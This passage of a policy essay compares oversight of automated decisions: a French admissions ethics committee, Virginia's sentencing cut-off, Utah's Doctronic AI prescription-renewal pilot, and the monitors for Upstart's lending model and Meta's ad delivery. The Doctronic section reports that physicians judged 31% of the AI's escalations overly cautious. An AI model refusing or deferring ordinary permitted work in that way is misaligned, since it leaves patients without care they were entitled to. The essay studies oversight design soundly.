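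Those powers give the ministry considerable control over its critics. The members also come largely from the education system. News Tank's *Parcoursup : « Continuer à améliorer la transparence des critères de classement »* (2024) identified the chair, Gilles Roussel, as a university president, and universities run many of the courses whose choices the committee examines. But the committee reports every year to both Parliament and the minister, so the ministry can't keep the committee's findings private.

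The committee has better access to data than its British counterpart. The ministry's Parcoursup service gives it a file every year. The Comité éthique et scientifique de Parcoursup et Mon Master's *8e rapport annuel au Parlement* (2026) uses this file to measure how long applicants wait for the offer they eventually accept. The share of admitted applicants who had waited more than 45 days fell from 12% in 2021 to 8% in 2025. But the ministry does not record how applicants move around the site, so the committee can't tell whether the order of search results affects their choices. The committee also has no audit sample of refused applications.

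The Comité éthique et scientifique de Parcoursup has also examined the software. In its first report, in 2019, it praised the published description of the national algorithm but asked for a version that ordinary families could understand. It wanted the ministry to check the program as rigorously as engineers check aircraft and railway software, and suggested then proving mathematically that the code matched its specification.

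### Advice that officials took, and advice they did not

The French committee's best-documented success took several years and had little effect at first. An applicant who is waiting on ten courses slows ten queues. If applicants ranked those courses, an offer from their second choice would automatically release their place in the queue for everything below it. The committee asked for this repeatedly. In 2022, according to the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur's *Parcoursup* (2022), it proposed that applicants still waiting in mid-July should rank their choices. The ministry introduced a ranking in early July 2023, which the committee later concluded was too late to have more than a marginal effect.

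In 2025 the ministry moved the ranking to early June. Waiting lists shrank, but offers did not speed up. The committee attributed this partly to the loss of overbooking, which lets courses make more offers than they have places because many applicants decline. The ministry had cancelled all overbooking on 6 June in case the ranking made people more likely to accept. It encouraged courses to turn overbooking back on afterwards, but many did not. For 2026 the ministry planned to help them reset it quickly. The committee was still in place to see the data, including data that undermined its own earlier advice on timing.

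Other advice has had no effect. For eight years the committee has asked selective courses to explain the simple criteria they use to reject applicants. They still do not, although the ministry's guidance explicitly tells them to. This weakens the idea that the committee fails only because it cannot give orders, since the ministry's instructions have not worked either. There are thousands of courses, and each is responsible for its own criteria.

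That excuse does not apply to the platform's search engine, because the ministry controls its code. In 2023 the committee asked the ministry to publish the rules that decide which course appears first when several match a search equally well. The ministry had not done so by April 2026, when the committee asked again. Yet the ministry cited the committee's agreement to defend the amount of Parcoursup code it had released, in a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of Parliament.

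Publicity has still had some effect there. A member of parliament cited the committee, among other critics, in a question to the government about opaque admissions criteria. In another written answer, the ministry said it had placed extra demands on courses because of the committee's recommendations. Without the annual reports, members of parliament would have had less to quote, and the ministry could have dropped the subject more easily.

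The British force has also turned down advice in public. In the West Midlands Police Ethics Committee's *EC Responses and Advice* (2020), a member reviewing a project on modern slavery asked for legal advice from outside the police. The force replied in writing that its joint legal service had already advised and that it was unclear what a second opinion would add. Readers may find that unconvincing, but they can at least see the request and the reason it was refused.

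With both committees, officials have tended to accept advice when they shared the committee's aim, such as faster offers or a chatbot that callers would tolerate, and when they could make the change themselves. French officials have been less willing to accept advice to disclose more, even where disclosure looks easy. Both committees depend on the operator to tell them what happened to their advice, and neither can compel an answer. The Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group wanted its pilot to include an agreed way of recording when and why police rejected its advice. In its 2026 report, the French committee went further and recommended that the ministry require every course to submit an analysis of the previous year's applications, and penalise those that do not.

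## The case for an outside body that can change or stop the system

The French education ministry has not answered the Parcoursup committee's request about its search engine, and has lost nothing by it. People who favour stronger oversight expect operators to ignore advice whenever following it would be expensive or embarrassing. They want an outside body to have the power to set the threshold, to grant and withdraw permission to run the system, or both.

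Suppose a state regulator could change or stop the invented benefits agency's system. When the April audit failed to show that rejections were within their risk limit, the regulator could order a higher threshold that week, and the director would have to find caseworkers for the extra files. An advisory committee would instead have to persuade the director, whose budget pays for those caseworkers.

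A regulator's authority can also help when it goes unused. An operator that needs permission has to hand over its data to get it, whereas the West Midlands committee relied on the police to bring their tools back for review. Directors also have a reason to take a request seriously if they know an order may follow, so the regulator need not threaten to shut the system down.

One objection to giving experts such power is that it is undemocratic. The legislature can answer this by choosing the goal and letting an expert body work out the score that meets it, as Virginia did for sentencing. A harder objection is that the outside body may have its own reasons for wanting the system to succeed. Utah's experiment with automated prescriptions tests this objection, because the state office that can stop the system also invited it into the state.

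### A cut-off score for keeping offenders out of prison

Virginia abolished parole for new felonies starting in 1995 and lengthened prison terms for violent offenders. To make room for these offenders, the legislature asked the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission whether the state could safely keep a quarter of its prison-bound nonviolent offenders out of prison. The commission is a permanent body, separate from the courts that would use its work.

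The commission followed offenders after their release and built a points score from traits associated with new convictions, including criminal record, age, sex, employment and marital status. After a pilot, courts across the state began using the score in July 2002 for drug, theft and fraud offenders whom the sentencing guidelines would otherwise have sent to jail or prison. Offenders who scored 35 points or below received a recommendation for an alternative such as probation.

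In 2003 the legislature asked whether the tool could recommend alternatives for more people without endangering the public. The commission re-examined its reoffending data and reportedly raised the cut-off by three points, to 38, starting in July 2004, after concluding that the change would not add significantly to the risk. Elected politicians had set the aim, and a standing body with the relevant data chose the cut-off. But somebody still had to decide how much extra risk was significant, and the legislature that made the request was also paying for the prisons, so a body that is independent of the courts may still be influenced by the state's budget.

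The commission also had no power beyond making recommendations. Judges in Virginia may depart from the guidelines, and doing so gives a defendant no grounds for appeal. Moving the cut-off therefore changed sentences only as far as judges followed the new recommendations.

The first major evaluation, *Offender Risk Assessment in Virginia* (2002) by Ostrom, Kleiman and colleagues, supported wider use of the score, but it covered the pilot and came out two years before the cut-off moved. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studied what happened once judges had the scores. Low scorers received shorter sentences and high scorers longer ones, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Judges also tended to be lenient with young defendants, even though being young raised a defendant's score.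 The change in the cut-off shows that an outside body can set a threshold, but neither study set out to measure the effect of moving it from 35 to 38, so it remains unclear whether 38 was better.

The same power would have more effect in a fully automated system. The benefits agency applies its threshold and sends rejection letters without a judge's review, so a new threshold would take effect with the next application.

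### Drug review boards and pharmacy software

A second American model is older and much more widespread. A 1990 federal law required states to set up drug utilization review programmes for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. When a pharmacist submits a claim electronically, software compares the prescription with the patient's earlier claims and checks for problems such as a dangerous interaction, a duplicate drug or a wrong dose. If it finds one, the pharmacist receives a warning within seconds. Depending on how the state has set up the check, the pharmacist can override the warning with a code or must get approval before the state will pay.

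Each state has a board of physicians and pharmacists that assesses how the criteria behind those checks work in practice and recommends that the state add, change or drop some of them. The board also reviews past claims for patterns of poor prescribing. This is close to a standing committee's job, and the members have the expertise to do it.

Under 42 CFR 456.716, the state Medicaid agency is responsible for the programme and may accept or reject the board's recommendations and decisions, so the board's endorsement alone does not make a criterion binding. Pharmacies have to deal with a criterion once the agency builds it into its claims system. The boards have a guaranteed place in the process, but only as advisers. Because they can't overrule the organisation that runs the software, they support the case for outside authority less strongly than their long history might suggest.

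Some evidence also counts against the usefulness of their retrospective work. *Retrospective drug utilization review, prescribing errors, and clinical outcomes* (Hennessy et al., 2003) examined six state Medicaid programmes and did not detect an effect on potential prescribing errors or hospital admissions. These reviews mostly led to letters that prescribers were free to ignore, so the result is weak evidence about a body that can change the software itself.

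### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

A 2024 Utah law created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can arrange temporary relief from regulations so that companies can test AI products. In January 2026 the state announced that Doctronic, a health technology company, would use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), this was the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in such decisions.

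The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Although its heading says "draft", it was signed electronically on 23 and 24 October 2025. A patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national prescription database. The patient then answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If the renewal seems appropriate under clinical guidelines, the software approves it for 30, 60 or 90 days. If the case is complex, the information conflicts or something looks unsafe, it escalates the request to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

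These escalations are the system's deferrals. The software turns away people whose identity or prescription it can't verify, but it is supposed to pass medical doubts to a physician instead of refusing the drug. It may not start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the original list had 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

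The state has power over the service because it would otherwise be illegal. Utah reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, and its Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to enforce that rule against the company for 12 months, as long as the company kept to the terms. The office does not have to prove that a patient has been harmed in order to act. It can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and the company loses its protection when it receives notice. The office's director can also amend the safety protocol in writing after consulting the division, and the office can require further safeguards.

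Physician review shrinks as the pilot grows.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review under the signed agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, and an analysis of escalated cases each quarter |

Press accounts of these phases differ from each other and from the signed text. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a 10% sample. Fortune (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, then 10%. The signed text uses a count of patients, with no separate quota for each category, and requires physicians to review every decision in phase two. The state repeated in April that clinicians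 would review phase-two prescriptions soon after the AI issued them. The director may amend the protocol, so a later written change could make the press accounts right. If each of the 1,000 patients made one request, a 10% sample would leave 900 requests unreviewed.

In phase two, physicians review every renewal, but only after the prescription has gone to the pharmacy. Their review can reveal a pattern of mistakes, and a physician may be able to phone a patient in time, but some patients will already have taken the drug. In phase three, physicians will read at most one in ten renewals.

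A more serious gap is that the agreement lists what the company must measure before moving on, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. Officials have said that the AI must show consistent safety in phase one. A committee with a risk limit could use its own rules to decide whether 91% agreement is enough or 99% is needed, while Utah's office has to decide as it goes. One of the listed measures, the share of eligible requests that the AI approves without modification, would improve if the AI became less careful.

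### The first five months

The state published results in May 2026. Out of every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended about 720 for renewal and escalated 280. The first physician to review the recommended renewals agreed with 91% of them, or about 655, and wanted more information on the other 65, which a second physician then reviewed. Together, the two physicians accepted 97% of the recommended renewals, leaving about 22 that neither accepted.

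Physicians thought 69% of the escalations were right and 31% were overly cautious. That 31% amounts to about 87 needless deferrals per 1,000 requests, more than the number of renewals the first physician questioned.

Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases behind the percentages, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Phase one was meant to cover 250 patients, some of whom renewed several prescriptions. If there were 250 requests, the 3% that neither physician accepted would be about eight prescriptions. With so few cases, that percentage could easily double in the next batch.

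The reviewing physicians also worked for Doctronic. They had professional duties of their own, and they did disagree with the software, but their employer needed good results to reach phase two. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, urged the Medical Licensing Board in June to oppose autonomous renewals unless independently validated evidence showed they were safe.

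The 97% figure deserves less weight than the 91%. A second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. If a second physician had also reviewed the 655 that the first accepted, some of those might have failed. The state later told the Medical Licensing Board that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. To establish that, two physicians would have to review the same cases independently, including cases where the first saw no problem.

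Both rates also depend on what information the AI collected, because physicians relied on it to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney disease and the AI had no laboratory results, the AI and the physician could make the same mistake. A reviewer with access to the patient's full medical record might have disagreed with the AI more often.

After about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The company used a published scale to rate its disagreements with physicians, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that existing safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. Because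 a physician had approved every prescription, the absence of serious incidents is stronger evidence that the AI and physicians are safe together than that the AI is safe alone.

### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on 20 April, recommending that it immediately suspend the programme pending further discussion. Eleven of the 14 members signed the letter. They wrote that they had learned of the agreement only when the system was already live. They also argued that a refill is a clinical decision, because a physician uses it to adjust the dose, look for side effects and check that the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without a proper assessment may therefore stay on an outdated treatment for years.

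The state refused the next day. The directors of the AI office and the licensing division replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They reminded the Board that its role was advisory, while the AI office had "absolute authority to modify or cancel the pilot". They also complained that the Board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

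The state had the better argument on the immediate danger. Suspending phase one would have removed a service in which a licensed physician authorised each prescription. The Board's concerns apply much more strongly to the later phases, and the state did not explain in its reply what evidence would justify moving to them.

The state's case was weaker on consultation. In its reply, it cited several medical professionals who reviewed the pilot before launch and suggested changes, many of which the state's AI office adopted. But in its proposal, which is part of the agreement, Doctronic had described the pilot as a chance for the state medical board to learn and to shape policy, and had promised to share performance results with the board. The state also relied on explanations that the AI office's director gave at the board's March meeting. Minutes from the Utah Medical Board (2026) list six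 members as present and eight as absent, and seven of those absent later signed the letter.

The Board's chair, Alan Smith, recalled in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that members were in effect told they had no say. The same report described the programme's overseers as five AI specialists, none of them a doctor. Utah had given the power to stop the system to a different body from the one with much of the relevant medical expertise.

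The two sides have since moved closer. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for June record a long discussion with the AI office, outside academics and the national federation of state medical boards. One member, James Sutton, observed that the discussion had started with how to do this and skipped whether to do it. Smith asked whether the Board even had the authority to propose a working group.

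The AI office's director, Zach Boyd, later told Fierce Healthcare that the office had set up a joint working group with the Board. Under a State of Utah plan, such a group would review the proposed scope of AI systems and the evidence on their competence and monitoring, then make recommendations to the Medical Board, which can itself only advise.

### What the office did with its authority

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy did not suspend the pilot, but on 6 May, 16 days after the Board's letter, its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed tighter conditions. Flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, would be removed from the pilot with the rest of its class. Patients on three blood-thinning drugs would have to answer questions about bleeding before every refill and see a physician after about 90 days. The AI would no longer be able to renew short courses of steroids on its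 own, and patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a recent blood test.

The office traced these drug-specific changes to public comments by members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards. It went further than those comments and read the company's terms of service, which denied any liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for renewals under the pilot.

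In the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, the office lists one drug removed, clearer procedures for others, new liability terms and stronger requirements on medical records. An independent evaluation had begun, and an outside party was to validate the company's data. The French committee has waited much longer for far smaller changes. The Board seems to have identified several of the problems in its public criticism, and the office had the authority to turn that criticism into conditions.

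The office was more cautious about medical records. Critics wanted the AI to see a patient's full record before renewing any prescription. The office conceded in its memorandum that a full record can contain test results, diagnoses and hospital notes that a list of past prescriptions lacks, and that these matter most for chronic disease, which the pilot treats. It still rejected a firm requirement, because about a fifth of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider and might lose access. It proposed instead that Doctronic recommend sharing the record or having a free video appointment, and note the reason if a patient declined.

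That may be a reasonable compromise, since many pharmacists and telehealth doctors also renew drugs without a full record. But part of the reasoning is flawed. The office argued that a full record would add little because the drug list already excluded medicines needing routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug that the memorandum itself uses as an example of when kidney tests are relevant.

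The office also argued that the pilot's remaining risks were probably worth taking for the data it would produce. An office that exists to run experiments has an interest in keeping them going, much as an operator has an interest in its own system. The office had announced this pilot as a "groundbreaking partnership" meant partly to show that safe AI could improve patients' use of medicines, and by June it had about 40 more proposals to consider. Officials say their only stake in the outcome is finding the best policy, and they did impose terms that Doctronic probably didn't welcome. Still, their incentives differ from those of a body whose only job is to protect patients.

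The office has tried to broaden its advice through a healthcare advisory group that includes clinicians, academics, a state legislator and an investor. The group also includes Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law who had publicly criticised the pilot's contract as unclear about who is accountable if the AI injures someone.

Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one. The Medical Board's September agenda, from the Utah Division of Professional Licensing (2026), lists an update on the AI working group but gives no details. The agreement's first 12 months ended on 24 October 2026. If the pilot is still running under that agreement in December, the office must have granted the one extension it allows, of up to a year. The agenda and the agreement do not show whether the office did so, whether phase two has begun, or what the independent evaluation found.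 Utah promised at launch to publish its findings, and these are the ones patients would most need.

Stopping the pilot would be fairly easy while it is small, since a few hundred patients could go back to their own doctors or book a video appointment. The company's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of people in Utah could use the system in its first year. With that many users, the office would have the same legal power to cancel the pilot, but using it would be much harder. Cancellation could leave people without medicines, and the office would have to weigh that harm against whatever had gone wrong.

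### Who may loosen the system

The finding that 31% of escalations were overly cautious could be taken as a reason to relax the system. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medications in response. But in a data sheet quoted by TechTarget, the state office welcomed overcaution in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it, although less of it would eventually improve access to care.

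It is unclear whether Doctronic needs the office's consent to change the thresholds at which its AI escalates a case. The company has to follow the safety protocol in the agreement, and only the office's director can approve amendments to that protocol. But the protocol doesn't specify the "predetermined safety thresholds" of complexity above which the AI will escalate a case, and it provides for regular updates to the system's "safety parameters". The company could therefore treat a new threshold as a routine update. The office could insist that it was an amendment, and would probably prevail because it can cancel the whole agreement.

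The office would first have to find out about the change. The company's monthly reports must include numbers of renewals and refusals, agreement rates, complaints and a general technology assessment. The agreement does not expressly require the company to report a new threshold, though the office can ask for any relevant information. A sudden drop in escalations might alert officials, but a change in the kinds of patients applying could look the same in a monthly total. Mello has warned more generally that vendors may be able to alter a tool significantly after its adoption without the scrutiny it received at the start.

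Loosening the escalation settings is risky because it could remove necessary escalations along with unnecessary ones. Of the 280 escalations in every 1,000 requests, physicians thought 87 were unnecessary and 193 were right. If the company halved the number of escalations without distinguishing between the two kinds, the AI would renew about 43 prescriptions that didn't need a physician and about 97 that did. A well-designed change would do much better, but nobody can tell how much better from the existing results, because they describe the old settings.

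The office could settle the matter with a short amendment. Doctronic could make the AI more cautious without permission, so that it could respond immediately to a newly discovered danger. To make the AI less cautious, the company would need written approval, and physicians would again check every renewal in advance for the first patients under the new settings. The amendment would delay improvements that most patients would welcome, and some people would wait for a physician they didn't need. But without it, physicians in phase three would read no more than a tenth of the renewals that a looser setting had let through, and the quarterly analysis of escalated cases would miss them all because the AI would no longer be escalating them.

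## The case for a temporary outside monitor with numerical targets

Utah's agreement with Doctronic lists what the company must measure but not what results are good enough. Supporters of temporary monitors want a contract or court settlement to set written targets and deadlines in advance, name an outside monitor, and guarantee the monitor access to the operator's data.

Suppose rejected applicants sued the invented benefits agency. To settle, the agency might agree to reduce the upper confidence limit on its rate of wrong rejections to 10% by December, and to let a named firm draw the audit samples. The firm could then report a pass or a fail, whereas a general committee could spend a year debating whether a limit of 13% was serious. The West Midlands committee's minutes contain no comment on the fall in one tool's precision to 38%. A monitor with a written minimum of, for example, 50%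 would have had to report a failure.

An operator may open its files to an outside monitor for two years even if it would refuse to do so indefinitely. A specialist firm can also supply statisticians whom a permanent committee could not afford.

### The agreement to monitor Upstart

Upstart is an American company that uses AI to assess and price personal loans for partner banks. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart's use of education data might disadvantage people who had attended historically Black colleges or colleges with many Hispanic students. Upstart disputed the findings, but it stopped grouping colleges by average entrance-test scores. That December it signed the *Auditing Agreement* (2020) with the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights organisation.

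The agreement made the law firm Relman Colfax the monitor. Upstart would pay up to $1.75 million for the work, and the fee could not depend on the findings. Upstart also had to give the monitor the data it needed for its tests and adopt its recommendations within a commercially reasonable time. In return, the two groups promised not to sue Upstart for lending discrimination while the agreement lasted. The monitor could publish its methods and general findings, but not Upstart's specific test results.

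### Testing for disparities in approval

Upstart's model predicts whether a borrower will default or repay early, and the platform turns that prediction into an interest rate. If the rate exceeds every eligible bank's maximum, the platform rejects the applicant.

Lenders outside the mortgage market rarely know an applicant's race, so the monitor used estimates based on surname and address. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021) gives the example of someone with a 50% probability of being Black and a 50% probability of being white, who counts as half a person in each group.

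The monitor then divided the approval rate for Black applicants by the rate for white applicants. For example, if the platform approved 51% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, the ratio would be 0.85. The monitor considered the gap large enough to investigate if the ratio was below 0.90. The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in early 2021 and, by Upstart's own figures, was still below it in early 2022. Women also had a lower approval rate than men, but their ratio was above 0.90. Upstart responded that such gaps were "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

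The monitor did not adjust the ratio for credit scores or other signs of creditworthiness. Adjusting it would have assumed that the lender needs those particular signs, when another combination might predict repayment equally well and reject fewer Black applicants. Because the ratio is unadjusted, a low one does not prove illegal discrimination. Under US law, a lending practice that disproportionately harms a protected group can be illegal if a less harmful alternative could reasonably serve the lender's legitimate needs as well. The monitor's next task was to look for such an alternative model.

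### The search for a less discriminatory model

The monitor's software tried many subsets of the variables already in Upstart's model. For each subset, it tuned the settings, retrained the model, and calculated the prediction error and the approval ratios. The monitor would not recommend a model that pushed another group's ratio below 0.90 or made predictions meaningfully less accurate for another group.

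Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) concentrates on two candidates.

| Change from Upstart's existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average prediction error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Applicants accepting a loan offer | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |
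| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher, and at least 0.90 |

The error measure, whose details are confidential, covers both default and early repayment. When the monitor looked at default alone, Model 2 did as well as the existing model. This matters because a model that approved more people because it failed to identify likely defaulters could leave borrowers with debts they can't repay.

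The profit figures are less reliable. They assume the existing model's predictions are correct, although the monitor's tests suggested the model overestimated defaults. They also can't show how rejected applicants would have repaid, a gap that also limits banks' checks on their own models.

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished its analysis. The monitor instead asked Upstart to run the same kind of search on future versions. The agreement called for a report every four months, but the four public reports came out seven, ten and 18 months apart. A monitor that works this slowly may test a model that the operator has already replaced.

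### The dispute over lost accuracy

Upstart and the monitor never agreed on how much accuracy a fairer model could lose. The existing model's average error varies with the data used to test it. The monitor calculated a standard error of 10 points, meaning that a fresh test had about a 68% chance of giving an average within 10 points of the original. Upstart had accepted that much uncertainty when it adopted the model, so the monitor argued that an alternative within the same range should also be good enough. Model 2 fell within that range, but Model 4 did not.

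Upstart preferred to run both models on the same data and measure the difference between them directly. Upstart had the better statistical argument, because a model that does slightly worse than another on every sample is the worse model, even if both models' results vary by more than that from sample to sample. The monitor's range also shrinks as testing increases. The monitor had used five rounds of testing, but Upstart normally used at least 15, which would have brought the range closer to 5 points. Model 2, at 4.8, would barely have passed. The monitor thought 5 points was probably too narrow because the extra rounds were not independent. Even so, the accuracy a lender must give up should not depend on how many times it tests its model.

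The monitor answered that a difference can be real and still too small to matter. In one experiment, an alternative model was 8.9 points worse than a baseline on loans from the period used to build both, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. The monitor interpreted this result cautiously, partly because it had used later data to decide which variables to drop. Upstart's own practice was also some evidence against the monitor's answer. The company typically replaced its model for an average gain of one point, so it evidently did not regard 4.8 points as trivial.

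But a lender whose rule allows no measurable loss in performance could search diligently before every update and almost never adopt a fairer model. Developers build the existing model to score as well as possible on the lender's chosen measure, so a fairer alternative will often score slightly worse. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) warns that testing of this kind could become "window-dressing". Upstart said that its approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor had not verified this.

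The parties could have avoided some of this trouble by agreeing at the start on the largest loss of accuracy or profit that Upstart would accept. The agreement required only that an alternative "maintain" the model's predictiveness, without setting a number, and the parties spent the final 18 months failing to agree on one.

Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations. It now tests for disparities before every model update and searches for alternatives whenever a ratio falls below 0.90. On its face, the agreement required Upstart to adopt the accuracy standard too. But the groups had promised not to enforce the agreement in court. Their remedy for a breach was to end it, which would have freed them to sue over the lending itself. The prospect of a lawsuit did not change Upstart's position, and the monitoring ended in an impasse in March 2024 (Student Borrower Protection Center, *Independent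 Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse*, 2024).

### Meta's housing advertisements

Meta, which owns Facebook, accepted firmer targets in a settlement with the US Justice Department over who is shown housing advertisements. The case did not involve decisions on housing applications, so it provides no evidence about wrong approvals or rejections, but it does show how an outside reviewer works when numerical targets are fixed in advance.

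An advertiser chooses an eligible audience, and Meta's software then picks who within it sees the ad. In June 2022 the Justice Department alleged that this software used personal data in ways that skewed the audience by sex and race, violating the Fair Housing Act. Meta settled within days. It paid a $115,054 penalty, then the maximum under the Act, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System to bring the actual audience closer to the eligible one.

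The variance is roughly the share of an advertisement's views that would have to move from one group to another for the two audiences to match. If women are half the eligible audience but receive 42% of the views, the variance is 8%. In a letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out how many advertisements had to have a variance within 10% and how many within 5%. These targets rose in three stages during 2023. The figures below are for advertisements with more than 1,000 views, which were the vast majority.

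| Variance | Target, April 2023 | First result | Target, December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex, 10% or less | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race or ethnicity, 10% or less | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race or ethnicity, 5% or less | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target in the five reporting periods up to August 2024, sometimes narrowly. In late 2023, when the final targets first applied, 81.3% of advertisements with at least 300 views had a variance within 10% for race or ethnicity, against a target of 80.1%. Many audiences were still skewed, and in the summer of 2024 almost a third of the larger advertisements had a racial variance above 5%.

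The reviewer was Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and the Justice Department accepted. Meta had to provide any information necessary to verify its compliance, and the court could settle disputes over access, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. Guidehouse recalculated Meta's results every four months. In its fifth report, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), its figures matched Meta's exactly.

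That match offers only limited reassurance because Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied for each advertisement. It had no data on individual viewers, so it built an artificial dataset to test the earlier steps, including how Meta sampled its users and estimated their race. It found that the results were sensitive to how confident Meta had to be before assigning someone to a racial group, but accepted Meta's 50% cut-off as reasonable and consistent with other work. It also found that Meta's calculations left out some views and that some samples were too small, but the combined effect was smaller than the margin by which Meta had met its targets. A general committee would probably not have done such detailed work. However, Guidehouse had a mandate only to verify the agreed measure, not to replace it with a better one.

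### What the targets left out

Suppose a housing advertisement goes to an audience split evenly between men and women, and receives 6,000 views from men and 4,000 from women. Meta could bring the variance to zero by showing it to women 2,000 more times or to men 2,000 fewer times, but the second approach would not help any woman find a home. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025), by Upturn, a nonprofit that studies technology and civil rights, calls the second approach "leveling down" and points out that it would satisfy the targets.

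*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts* identifies two more loopholes. The targets count views instead of people, so repeated views by the same few women can improve the figures. Meta could also apply the system only to small advertisers. The study does not establish that Meta exploited either loophole. In its experiments with real advertisements, the system reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget would reach fewer people.

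A second target, such as a minimum number of different people reached per dollar spent, could have closed much of this gap. The Upstart monitor made a similar check. An approval ratio can also improve if a lender rejects more white applicants, but the monitor reported that both candidate models would approve more Black applicants and lead to more loans overall. Targets do narrow attention, but a monitor free to report other measures can limit this problem.

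### Before the monitor arrives and after it leaves

Upstart told its monitor that it had developed a better technique for finding fairer models. It planned to use the technique to reduce disparities only when an approval ratio fell below 0.80, unless the model was also overestimating a group's risk of default. The monitor recommended using it below 0.90. Because the two could not agree and the monitor's work was nearing its end, the monitor did not check whether the technique worked. Since March 2024, the agreement has given no outsider a right to check, and Upstart can replace its model as often as it likes.

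The Meta settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)* lists five reports by the monitor, Guidehouse, the last from October 2024 and updated that December. The department last updated that page and a separate page on Meta's compliance in January 2025, so neither can show whether Meta met its targets for the remaining year and a half, whether the term ended on schedule, or whether Meta kept the system running afterwards.

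Monitors also tend to start late. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported on the potential for discrimination in Facebook's advertising, but Meta's first numerical targets didn't take effect until 2023. The case reached the Justice Department through a complaint by the federal housing department. Upstart's monitor started within a year of the first public criticism and without a lawsuit, but only because an advocacy group had studied the company's loans. People who are never shown an advertisement don't know to complain, and a rejected borrower can't tell whether another model would have approved the loan. Operators whose errors are hardest to see from outside are therefore the least likely to get a monitor.

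Much of a monitor's effectiveness also comes from the threat of a lawsuit. The Justice Department had said that it would resume its case if Meta's system failed, according to IoT World Today's *Meta Unveils New Ad Algorithms to Settle DOJ Lawsuit*. An operator that has done nothing obviously wrong has less reason to agree to a monitor. A legislature could require a monitor before launch, and could have it hand its data access, tests and targets to a standing committee when it leaves. At the benefits agency, the committee could then keep drawing the same samples after the firm's contract ended, and tighten or replace any target that the agency had learned to meet without making better decisions.

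## The case for letting audit evidence set the limits of automation

Upstart and its monitor could not agree on a number for 18 months, and Upstart's model kept pricing loans throughout. An internal committee, an advisory panel or a regulator can run into the same trouble, because the system keeps deciding cases while people argue about whether its errors are serious. Supporters of a fifth approach would have the system start with no permission to decide anything. It would be given permission for one range of scores at a time, when recent audits showed that errors in that range were within the risk limit. If the evidence later became outdated, the permission would lapse automatically and people would decide those cases.

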